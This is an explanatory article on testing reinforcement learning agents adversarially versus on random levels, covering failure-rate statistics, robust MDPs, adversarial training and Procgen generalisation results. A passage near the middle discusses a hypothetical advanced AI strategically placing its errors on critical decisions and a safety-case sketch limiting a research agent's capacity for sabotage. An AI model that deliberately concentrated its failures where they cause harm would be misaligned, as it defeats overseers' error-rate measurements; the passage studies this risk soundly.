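# Adversarial failure search in reinforcement learning and performance on the training distribution

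## Testing a reinforcement learning agent at random and at its worst

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one such as a maze, a road or a board game, and receives numerical rewards that depend on how well it does. Training adjusts the agent over many attempts so that it collects more reward. Such agents play games, drive simulated cars and keep simulated robots upright, and their average performance is often very good.

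An agent can do well on average and still fail badly in some cases. For example, it may reach the goal in nearly every maze but get stuck in one particular maze every time. Researchers look for such cases with an adversary, which is any procedure, learned or not, that chooses situations to make the agent do badly. Finding these failures is easier than working out what they imply about the agent in ordinary situations, meaning those drawn at random from the same source as its training. It is also harder to tell whether further training on the failures makes the agent fail less often there.

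### Levels and the distribution P

An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and its policy, now almost always a neural network, turns that observation into an action. Policies often output a probability for each action instead of a single action. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, and training aims to maximize the expected return. In two-sided games, agents are commonly trained by self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself, often older ones, so that its opponents improve as it does.

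Researchers long tested agents on the same environment they had trained them on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised this practice and described an alternative, an environment that comes as a large collection of levels. A level is one concrete setting of the environment, such as a single maze layout or a starting pose, and it changes only between episodes. In many environments a number called a seed determines the level, so the same seed always produces the same level.

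Here x denotes a level, and P denotes the distribution from which the generator draws levels in training. The agent trains on only a finite sample of levels from P, sometimes a few hundred. A random test runs the agent on new levels drawn independently from P, without selecting for difficulty. The support of P is the set of levels with non-zero probability under P. If the generator always places at least ten walls, a maze with one wall is outside the support, even if it looks easy.

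### Failure rate and worst case

Now fix one agent and decide what counts as failing: not reaching the goal in time, say, or falling over. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails on level x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The failure rate p is the average of f over P,

p = Σ P(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all levels (for continuous quantities such as joint angles it becomes an integral). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, set up the problem in this form. The worst case is the largest value of f(x) over some set of allowed levels.

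Average and worst-case failure rates can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a generator produces a million equally likely mazes. One agent always fails on 20 of them and never on the rest, so its average failure rate is 1 in 50,000 and its worst-case failure rate is 1. Another agent fails with probability 0.01 on every maze, so its worst-case failure rate is also 0.01, but it fails 500 times as often as the first agent on random mazes.

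It also follows that we learn little about p from finding a single failure. If f(x) = 1 for some level x, then p is at least P(x), but if the generator can build 10²⁰ equally likely mazes, that bound is only 10⁻²⁰, too small to be useful. The total probability of all the levels where the agent fails for the same reason is what matters, and a search for one bad level does not measure it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) accordingly separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

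An agent's worst case also depends on which test conditions are allowed. Every agent fails a maze whose goal is walled off, so the failure gives no information about the agent. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore count a test as valid only if some sequence of actions passes it, and they use additional agents to show that the failures in three of their four environments were avoidable. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, warn of a related problem in training, where an agent prepared for the worst case over an extremely large set of conditions ends up choosing all actions with equal probability because no better policy works in all of them.

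The failure probability f is specific to one agent at one point in its training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran the final versions of three agents on situations from their training logs. Of 10,658 starting poses for a simulated humanoid, 439 that had failed in the logs now passed, and 406 that had passed now failed. The failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 6.6%, although more than half of the logged failures now passed. In a parking task the rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, while for a driving agent it rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a pose with f(x) = 0.5 can fail on one run and pass on the next. Either way, a list of old failures describes the current agent poorly, even where the old failure rate is still about right.

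### The cost of random testing

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability p is to run the agent on random levels and measure how often it fails. This estimate is unbiased, but it requires a great many episodes when failures are rare.

Suppose that n independent random tests produce no failure at all. If the true failure rate were e, this would happen with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives

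n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e,

because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small e, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers some side effect, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for that case, 1 − α^(1/n), with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence.

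To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random episodes without a failure. For 1 in 1,000,000, it takes about 3,000,000. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the 95% upper limit to roughly 1 in 6,300, above the target. Uesato and colleagues point out that, in general, confidence in a failure rate below e takes at least on the order of 1/e episodes. One of their simulated humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even a 95% chance of seeing a single fall would have taken more episodes than its training did.

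Measuring average return takes far fewer episodes than measuring the rate of a rare failure, which is one reason rare failures go undetected. If returns lie between 0 and 1, 15,000 random episodes are enough for 95% confidence that the true average is no more than 0.01 below the measured one, by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). But an agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 22% chance of completing all 15,000 without failing.

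Lin and colleagues provide a check on this arithmetic with agents that fail more often. They ran four trained agents on 100,000 random starting conditions each, then measured how many random tests it took to reach the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. In theory, the average should be about 1/p, where p is the probability that the agent fails a random test.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | 1/p | Average tests to first failure |
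|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 226 | 442 | 492 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 610 | 533 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 |
| Walking humanoid | 112 | 893 | 1,261 |

The match is about as close as 20 repetitions allow. Waiting times for rare events have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so each average has a standard error of about 22%. Even the humanoid figure is within two standard errors.

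The same experiments show why the failure rate can't be inferred from how quickly a search finds a failure. The paper's own search method first tries the conditions that look hardest, which for the cart are the edges of the permitted range of positions and speeds. It found a failure after 63 tests on average, but reading that as a failure rate of 1 in 63 would overstate the true rate sevenfold. On the same task, four rival search methods all took longer on average than random testing, with the slowest averaging 2,341 tests. Three of the four use the reward as a guide, but every successful episode with the cart earns exactly the same reward, so the reward gives no guidance until the agent has already failed.

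### What an adversary controls

Adversaries differ in which part of the problem they can change, and this largely decides whether their choices stay inside the support of P.

| The adversary chooses | Example | Inside the support of P? |
|---|---|---|
| The level | The walls of a maze | Yes, if the generator could have produced it |
| The starting state | A robot's pose and speed | Yes, within the range used in training |
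| Physical disturbances | A shove, or extra friction | Only if training included them |
| The observation | Noise on the camera image | Usually not |
| The opponent's moves | A goalkeeper who never stands up | The moves are legal, but the opponent is usually new |

Schott and colleagues mainly distinguish tampering with observations from tampering with the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. A false observation does harm only if it changes what the agent does next, whereas a shove directly changes the actual state and everything that follows. An adversary may act at every step, pushing a robot in response to what it is doing, or once per episode, setting a quantity such as friction. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the second kind as adversarial domain randomisation. Ordinary domain randomisation has no adversary and draws such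 settings at random from a broad fixed distribution. In both cases the setting stays fixed for the whole episode, so it is part of the level.

Altering an agent's observations is a powerful attack but a somewhat unrealistic one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that an attacker can seldom edit what another agent perceives. A pedestrian can step in front of a car but cannot add noise to selected pixels of its camera image. They instead used an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained to beat one fixed agent, the victim, through ordinary moves in a shared environment. Their victims had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, so P is a distribution over those old versions. An opponent trained to exploit one victim, whether in simulated wrestling or in Go, is very unlikely to be among them, even if all its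 moves are within the rules.

Even a situation inside the support can be extremely unlikely in training. If training gives a robot a random push to the left or right at each of 100 steps, an adversary that picks the most harmful sequence of pushes stays within the support, but chance would produce that sequence only about once in 10³⁰ episodes. Selecting among ordinary levels also changes the distribution. The adversary of Uesato and colleagues draws a large batch of levels from P and runs the agent only on the one that a learned predictor rates most dangerous. Training could have supplied every level it tries, but the agent's failure rate on these levels is not an estimate of p.

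### Three questions about a found failure

Suppose an adversary finds a maze in which the agent never reaches the goal. The maze might be a nearly empty room, unlike anything the agent met in training because the generator always builds dense corridors. Or the agent might get lost whenever the goal lies behind two left turns in a row, a pattern that appears in one random maze in 500. The agent fails on the found maze in both cases, but only the second weakness adds noticeably to p, the agent's failure rate on mazes drawn from the training distribution P. To tell the cases apart, one can estimate how often P produces mazes of that sort and how often the agent fails on them.

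To test whether a failure recurs in other agents, the tester keeps the maze and replaces the agent with one that started training from another random seed or has another network design. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this with three-dimensional mazes in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, and found that failures carried over even between quite different architectures. Such transfer suggests a shared cause in the training levels or training method, rather than an accident of one network. Transfer does not make the maze any more likely under P, and the generator may never build a maze even if every trained agent fails in it.

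After adversarial training, in which the agent practises on mazes an adversary chose, it may solve all of those mazes. Robustness has transferred, in the sense that matters here, only if the agent's failure rate on fresh random mazes from P has fallen too. That rate may have fallen, or the agent may have learned to cross empty rooms and gained nothing in corridors. It may even have become worse in corridors, because practice on rare mazes replaced practice on common ones. Settling this requires random tests of the agent before and after training, and comparing two low failure rates takes even more mazes than measuring one. Showing that the failure rate has halved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, with a difference of two standard errors, takes about 240,000 random mazes for each version of the agent.

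## When robustness to an adversary implies fewer random failures

An agent that rarely fails on any single level also rarely fails on random ones. Let L be the set of levels that an adversary may choose from, and suppose that f(x) ≤ e for every level x in L. Suppose also that the training distribution P draws levels only from L. Then the failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ Σ P(x) e = e,

because the probabilities P(x) add up to 1. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it.

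The argument holds for any distribution over L, so a tester who doesn't know which mazes an agent will meet can still bound its failure rate. Similarly, the agent's average return is at least as high as its lowest expected return on any level in L.

If P draws levels from outside L with probability d, the bound weakens to p ≤ e + d. For example, an agent may cope with every friction setting in some range, but if 5% of training episodes use friction outside that range, it could fail in all of that 5%. Enlarging L to include everything P can draw removes the d term but makes f(x) ≤ e harder to satisfy. Suppose a maze generator walls off the goal in one maze in 1,000. If L includes those mazes, no agent satisfies f(x) ≤ e for any e below 1, although a good agent would fail on only 0.1% of random mazes.

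### Robust Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting for worst-case guarantees is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. In the robust version, the designer knows only that the true transition probabilities T lie somewhere in an uncertainty set U. The aim, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out, is to find the policy π that achieves

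max over π of ( min over T in U of R(π, T) ),

where R is the expected return. One can picture a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the T that does the most harm.

A maze layout determines where every move leads, so each maze corresponds to one T, and the set L of allowed mazes corresponds to U. The objective does not include the distribution P, so a maze that the generator builds once in a billion episodes can determine which policy counts as best.

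Many algorithms for these problems assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately. The assumption makes the computation manageable, but it allows levels that no generator would build. Suppose one maze blocks the left-hand passage to the goal and another blocks the right-hand passage. Each maze has a solution, but the smallest rectangular set containing both also contains a maze with both passages blocked. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) describes the policies that result from this assumption as very conservative, particularly when the uncertainty set is large.

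### When a search finds nothing

To use the bound p ≤ e, one has to know that f(x) ≤ e on every level in L. An adversarial search that finds no failure does not establish this, because the worst level in L may be much worse than the worst one the search found. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) introduced the term "obscurity" for this gap in neural networks. A network can have high obscurity because an attack relies on the network's gradients to find failures and those gradients are uninformative. The failures still exist, and a different attack may find them.

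Some searches must fall short because the worst case is hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether the worst-case return falls below a given value can be NP-hard, a level of difficulty widely considered intractable. The proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses the problem of deciding whether a network of towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. A traveller earns a reward at each visit to the starting town and has no decisions to make. The adversary sets the probabilities of taking each road, under the condition that the probabilities of arriving at each town also add up to 1. It does the most harm by keeping the traveller away from the start for as long as possible, and the longest possible delay is a full tour of all the towns. Computing the traveller's worst-case return would therefore reveal whether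 such a tour exists. This result concerns the hardest instances of the problem, and the worst case for a particular maze agent may be easy to find.

The number of levels is an obstacle even when each test is simple. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely levels, and the agent either always fails or never fails on each one. An adversary tests 10,000 levels and finds no failures. This rules out failure on 1% of the levels, but the agent could fail on all the others. If a tester had drawn those 10,000 levels at random, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The adversary's tests don't support this conclusion unless it chose levels with known probabilities, which importance weighting can correct for.

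Testing takes more episodes when the agent fails on some levels only some of the time. About 300 random episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1%. Showing that f(x) is below 1% on each of the million levels takes about 300 runs per level without a failure, or 300 million episodes.

An unsuccessful search can still be good evidence if the adversary is good at finding failures. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed checking this by modifying the system so that it has a known weakness, then running the same attack on it. If the attack misses the weakness, its failure to break the original system means little. The same check would work for a maze agent. One could make a copy of the agent that stops whenever it meets a particular pattern of walls, and see whether the adversary finds a maze with that pattern. Some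 searches would do badly on this check, such as the four that were slower than random testing on the cart-balancing task.

The adversary should also adapt to the agent under test. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), surviving attacks that ignore the defence is necessary but not sufficient, and a worst-case claim has to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Adversarial training makes this requirement harder to meet, because the agent has practised on the kind of level its adversary tends to pick. If the same adversary later finds no failures, the agent may have become robust, or its remaining failures may be on levels that adversary rarely picks.

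### Where a change in the failure rate comes from

Since a proof that f(x) is low everywhere is seldom available, one has to ask what retraining did to f on the levels that P actually produces. The change in the failure rate is

p(new) − p(old) = Σ P(x) [f(new, x) − f(old, x)].

Three groups of levels matter most in this sum:

- patched levels, which the adversary found and the agent then practised on;
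- levels that share a cause with them, where the old agent failed for the same reason;
- levels made worse, where the new agent fails more often than the old one.

Patched levels usually contribute very little to improvement on P, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Those outside the support of P contribute nothing, however well the agent learns them. Any large improvement therefore has to come from levels the adversary never showed the agent.

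Take 1,000,000 equally likely levels again, and suppose the agent always fails on 1,000 of them and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 0.1%. An adversary finds 10 of the failures, and the developers retrain the agent on those 10.

| Effect of retraining | Levels that still fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patches only the 10 found levels | 990 | 0.099% |
| Removes a shared cause behind 900 failures, including the 10 | 100 | 0.01% |
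| Removes that cause but breaks 2,000 other levels | 2,100 | 0.21% |

In each of these outcomes, the new agent succeeds on all 10 found levels, which the old agent failed. On random levels, one new agent fails about as often as the old one, another fails a tenth as often, and another fails more than twice as often. The new failures are easy to miss because the 2,000 levels affected are only 0.2% of the total and may have nothing in common with the levels the adversary found.

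Random testing can detect the larger changes with a reasonable number of tests. Detecting the fall to 0.01% at two standard errors takes about 5,400 random levels for each version of the agent, and detecting the rise to 0.21% takes about 10,000. Detecting the fall to 0.099% would take about 80 million random episodes for each version, which is 80 times the number of levels, so testing every level once would take fewer episodes.

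Adversarial training may reduce random failures only slightly, or may increase them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that adversarial training can generalise poorly and can harm performance on benign inputs. If it generalises poorly, the shared cause of adversarial and random failures would remain. It can harm performance because a neural network uses the same weights on every level, so an adjustment that helps on one level can change the agent's actions on another. Ordinary training has a similar effect. For the simulated humanoid discussed earlier, new failures on some starting poses cancelled out most of the gains on others.

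### The best worst case can have a poor average

The guarantee p ≤ e is useful only when e is small. Often no agent can achieve a small worst-case failure rate, and the policy that minimizes it may then be a poor choice for random levels.

Suppose policy A earns a return of 0.5 on every level. Policy B earns 0.9 on 99% of levels and 0 on the remaining 1%. A has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0, but B has the better average:

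0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891.

This is consistent with the earlier bound. Policy A's worst return guarantees an average of at least 0.5, and its average is exactly 0.5. Another policy could still have a higher average, even if its worst return is too low to give a useful guarantee.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how such a policy can arise. An agent keeps returning to a fork where one branch leads to a reward and the other to nothing. The adversary chooses which branch has the reward before the episode starts. If the agent has no memory, the policy with the best worst case is to pick a branch at random each time, which gets half the maximum reward on average whatever the adversary chose. Suppose that in training the reward is on the left in 99% of episodes. An agent that always goes left gets 99% of the maximum on average, but it gets nothing in the 1% of episodes where the reward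 is on the right.

Memory removes most of this conflict. An agent with memory can choose a branch at random once, see whether it gave a reward, and take the correct branch from then on. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's, this policy gets about 90% of the maximum return in expectation, whichever branch is rewarded. The average return an agent has to give up therefore depends partly on whether it can work out during the episode which level it is on.

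The worst-case objective can also fail to separate good policies from bad ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent tries to move from a state with no reward to one with rewards. One action succeeds with probability q and the other with probability 2q, and the adversary can set q anywhere from 0 to 0.5. At q = 0 neither action succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is optimal in the worst case. At q = 0.25, always taking the better action gives a return of 4.5 and always taking the other gives 2.9. Including a maze with a walled-off goal in L has the same effect, because every agent then has the same worst-case return.

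Abate and colleagues break such ties by choosing a policy only if no other does at least as well under all allowed conditions and better under some. They compared this rule with PRISM, a standard tool for analysing Markov decision processes, on grids where the agent sometimes slips. In each state, two kinds of action had equal worst cases, but one was better in milder conditions. PRISM's choice depended heavily on the order in which the program listed the actions. It picked the better kind in 85% to 90% of states when that kind came first, and in 21% to 23% when it came second. With the tie-breaking rule, the agent picked the better kind in every state. But the rule would not help with policies A and B, because A is strictly better in the worst case.

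Experiments with simulated robots show the same tension, though not for every method. Zouitine and colleagues compared training methods on 11 tasks in which the robot's mass, the friction and sometimes another property could vary. They measured each agent's worst and average scores over a uniform grid of settings. In one method, M2TD3, an adversary picks settings that lower the agent's estimated return. M2TD3 had a better worst-case score than domain randomisation on 9 of the 11 tasks, but a worse average score on 8. Across all the tasks, two older adversarial methods had worst-case scores little or no better than those of an agent trained on a single fixed setting, and their average scores were lower.

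Zouitine and colleagues' method, IWOCS, had a better average than domain randomisation on 9 of the 11 tasks and a better worst case than M2TD3 on 6. IWOCS searches for the setting where the current policy does worst, trains a separate agent for that setting, adds it to a collection and repeats. In each state it uses one of these specialists if their training covered that state, and otherwise uses an agent trained by domain randomisation. Its good average may therefore come partly from having several specialists and partly from the fallback agent. Its search can also stop too early, and the worst-case scores cover only settings on the grid, so the true worst case for any of these methods could be lower.

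In some problems, making a controller robust reduces its performance under the expected conditions very little. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares a robust controller with one designed for the expected conditions on 10 small, randomly generated control problems. The robust controller performed much better in the worst case and not substantially worse under the expected conditions.

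The size of the uncertainty set explains part of the difference between problems. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best worst-case reward is at most σH₀ below the best reward in the nominal model (the model without disturbances). Here σ is the size of the allowed disturbances and H₀ depends on the problem. If the uncertainty set includes the nominal model, the policy with the best worst case must do at least as well in the nominal model as in its worst case, so it gives up at most σH₀ of ordinary reward. A serious conflict like the one between policies A and B can arise only when the adversary can choose from a wide range of conditions.

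### From a low failure rate to the worst case

A low failure rate p only weakly limits the failure probability f(x) on the worst level. Because p includes the term P(x) f(x), f(x) ≤ p / P(x) for any level x that P can produce. With 1,000,000 equally likely levels and a failure rate of 0.1%, this gives f(x) ≤ 1,000, which adds no information because a probability is never greater than 1.

A low failure rate p limits how common bad levels are. By Markov's inequality, levels on which the agent fails with probability f(x) ≥ t have a total probability of at most p / t. If p is 0.1%, the levels on which the agent fails at least half the time make up at most 0.2% of random draws.

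Moderate changes in the distribution also have a limited effect on the failure rate. If no level becomes more than k times as likely as it was under P, the new failure rate is at most kp. With p at 0.1%, making some levels up to ten times as likely can raise the failure rate to at most 1%. An adversary that selects one level out of a million equally likely ones raises that level's probability a millionfold, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the failure rate.

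The agent might also choose where its failures occur. UK AISI raised this concern in a 2025 post about its alignment research, which deals with AI systems much more capable than a maze agent. Learning theory usually guarantees success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, for some small ε. It treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data distribution, but a sufficiently advanced system might control them strategically.

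Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong, and that 10 of the 10,000 are critical, meaning an error on any one of them could cause serious harm. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one lands on a critical decision is about 1%. A system that chooses where to err could put all 10 on the critical decisions. Both systems have an error rate of 0.1%, so measuring that rate more precisely would not distinguish them.

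*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible effect. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an isolated data centre. The argument depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to cause an unacceptable outcome. If sabotage took 50 bad actions in one run, an agent limited to 10 errors could not carry it out, wherever it placed them. To stop errors from adding up, the developers would reset the agent and the data centre after each run.

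The argument fails when a single bad action is enough to cause serious harm, so the sketch applies only to low-stakes uses. UK AISI's list of open problems includes how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining fraction ε of cases.

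## Measuring generalisation on random levels in Procgen and mazes

To measure a failure rate on the training distribution, a tester needs to keep drawing new levels from it, which isn't possible in a game with a fixed set of hand-made levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts at the far left and must jump over obstacles and dodge monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and the episode ends when the agent collects it, dies or uses up 1,000 steps. The average reward therefore shows how often the agent fails.

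### From a seed to a level

CoinRun's generator first uses the seed to pick a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The game has 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

In the standard experiment, researchers train the agent only on levels from a fixed set of seeds, say 500, then stop training and run it on levels from fresh seeds. Both sets of levels come from the same distribution P, and the difference in the agent's return between the two sets is the generalisation gap. Only the fresh seeds give an estimate of the failure rate p, because the agent has trained on the others. A fresh seed matches one of the 500 training seeds only about once in 8.6 million draws.

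Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. They repeated everything five times with new training sets and ran each final agent for 10,000 episodes. They also ran a version of the experiment, with three repetitions, on square mazes where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. The table gives their results as failure rates for the IMPALA-CNN network design, with memory added for the mazes.

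| Levels in training | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 33.4% | – | – |
| 500 | 0.8% | 19.8% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 15.2% | 7.9% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| 16,000 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

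With 500 training levels, the CoinRun agent fails more than 20 times as often on new levels as on familiar ones. Bringing the gap below one percentage point took 8,000 training levels in CoinRun and 64,000 in the mazes. An adversary could easily find levels that defeat the 500-level agent, since it fails on one new level in five. Finding one would confirm that the agent had seen too few levels, which a few dozen random tests would also show, but it would reveal nothing about rare weaknesses.

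IMPALA-CNN outperformed an older three-layer network on new CoinRun levels only when there were enough training levels. When trained on 100 levels, the older network failed on 33.2% of new levels, almost exactly as often as IMPALA-CNN. With unlimited training levels, it failed on 10.0%, compared with 1.7% for IMPALA-CNN.

Randomness during training also helped. In one experiment with 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, a disturbance that no adversary chose. In another, they rewarded the agent for acting less predictably. Each change improved results on new levels more than standard remedies such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

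### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games, because a single game is a narrow basis for conclusions about generalisation. The suite includes a harder version of CoinRun. In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions. The seed determines a level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. Once the level has started, the game responds deterministically to the agent's actions.

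Procgen's standard protocol trains agents on 500 levels of a game and tests them on the full distribution. An easier setting, used in most later work, has 200 levels and 25 million steps of training instead of 200 million. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalisation only starts to appear at about that number. A poor Procgen score therefore partly reflects a deliberate shortage of training levels, and the same agent would probably fail less if trained on more.

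In many of the games, a larger training set eventually improved results on the training levels themselves. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger set is normally harder to fit. It also happened in a variant of CoinRun with many coins per level, where the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easy levels teach skills the agent needs on hard ones, so a varied set works as a curriculum without anyone designing it. If so, an adversary that replaces ordinary levels with the hardest ones it can find may remove the easier levels that teach these skills.

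To test the effect of model size, they multiplied the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN by 2 and by 4, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 4 and 16. The larger networks learned faster and did significantly better on new levels. The older three-layer network hardly learned at all.

Another experiment trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, moving on to the next level only after a success. In most games, the agents got through the first several levels and appeared to be progressing well. But when the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

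Procgen's generators do not guarantee that every level can be solved, although Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% can. If an agent fails on 20% of levels, unsolvable levels could therefore account for at most 5% of its failures, but if it fails on 2%, they could account for up to half. A search for the worst level may also return an unsolvable one.

### Recent results

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents on increasingly large sets of generated Super Mario levels, and performance on 1,000 new levels generally improved as the sets grew. Researchers working on Procgen mostly keep the 200 training levels and change the network or the learning algorithm.

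*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changed how IMPALA-CNN summarises an image. The original network turns its final feature maps into one long list of numbers and feeds it to a layer that holds 84% of the network's parameters. That layer can tie an object's meaning to its exact position on the screen. Impoola averages each feature map into a single number before this layer. The largest version scored 17% higher than IMPALA-CNN on new levels, with 35% fewer parameters. It gained most in games where the view does not move with the agent.

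*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.40 on new levels in the easy setting, up from 0.33 for PPO, the algorithm most Procgen studies use. Their method learns to predict each action's return, and most of their changes stop those predictions from growing out of control. The method gained least in games with long routes and rare rewards, such as Maze and Heist.

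Jesson and Jiang (2024) reached 0.64 with 200 levels in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, well above both of these scores. They started from a method that scored 0.42, showed the agent the last 16 frames instead of one, and used a wider network that processed the frames as a sequence. A similar change with 8 frames and no extra width did not help PPO and made it worse in some games, so the gain depended on the learning algorithm as well as the network. Prioritized Level Replay, which changes how often the agent practises each training level, is also often tested on Procgen and belongs with the adversarial curricula discussed later.

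These averages give little information about how the agents fail. A normalised score of 1 is roughly the best possible return, and 0 is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In the easy version of CoinRun, such an agent still gets the coin half the time, so a score of 0.64 in that game would mean failing on 18% of new levels. Trumpp and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it drops the worst runs, which someone worried about failures would want to see.

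Papers also differ in which levels they test on. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes the training levels from the test and divides each score by PPO's, so its figures are on a different scale. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) evaluates agents on the same 200 levels they trained on, which is reasonable for comparing how well methods learn but does not test them on random levels.

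### Two ways to misread a Procgen score

A generalisation gap can look like ordinary overfitting even when the agent has learned nothing useful for new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents with a player that presses buttons at random. One of the games was Heist, where the player collects keys in a maze to reach a gem. After 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, the agents solved about 69% of those levels but only 30% of new ones. Random play solved 32% of the new levels, so training had given the agents no measurable advantage on mazes they hadn't seen.

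The other problem is how the agent picks its actions. The tester can sample actions from the PPO agent's probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari tested the same networks both ways on new levels after 8 million steps.

| Game | Drawing actions from the probabilities | Always the most probable action | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner (average return) | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
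| Heist (levels solved) | 29% | 5% | 32% |

In Miner, the same network does about five times as well as random play when it samples its actions, but only half as well as random play when it always takes the most probable one. One likely reason is that an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating useless moves, whereas some randomness eventually gets it out. In FruitBot, a game about collecting fruit, taking the most probable action gave the better return. Keshari's agents were weak at this stage, and the two rules should agree more closely for agents that put more probability on a single action.

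How the agent selects actions also affects adversarial search. Procgen levels are deterministic, so an agent that always takes its most probable action plays a given level the same way every time. Its failure probability f(x) is then 0 or 1, and one run is enough to determine which. A level that the agent always fails this way may be easy when it samples its actions.

Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 test on new levels. All 11 draw actions at random when testing PPO-style agents, but nine inherit this rule instead of setting it explicitly where the test runs. The choice of test levels also affected Keshari's comparison of two network designs on new Heist levels, where the p-value for the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws of levels.

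### How maze generators place walls, start and goal

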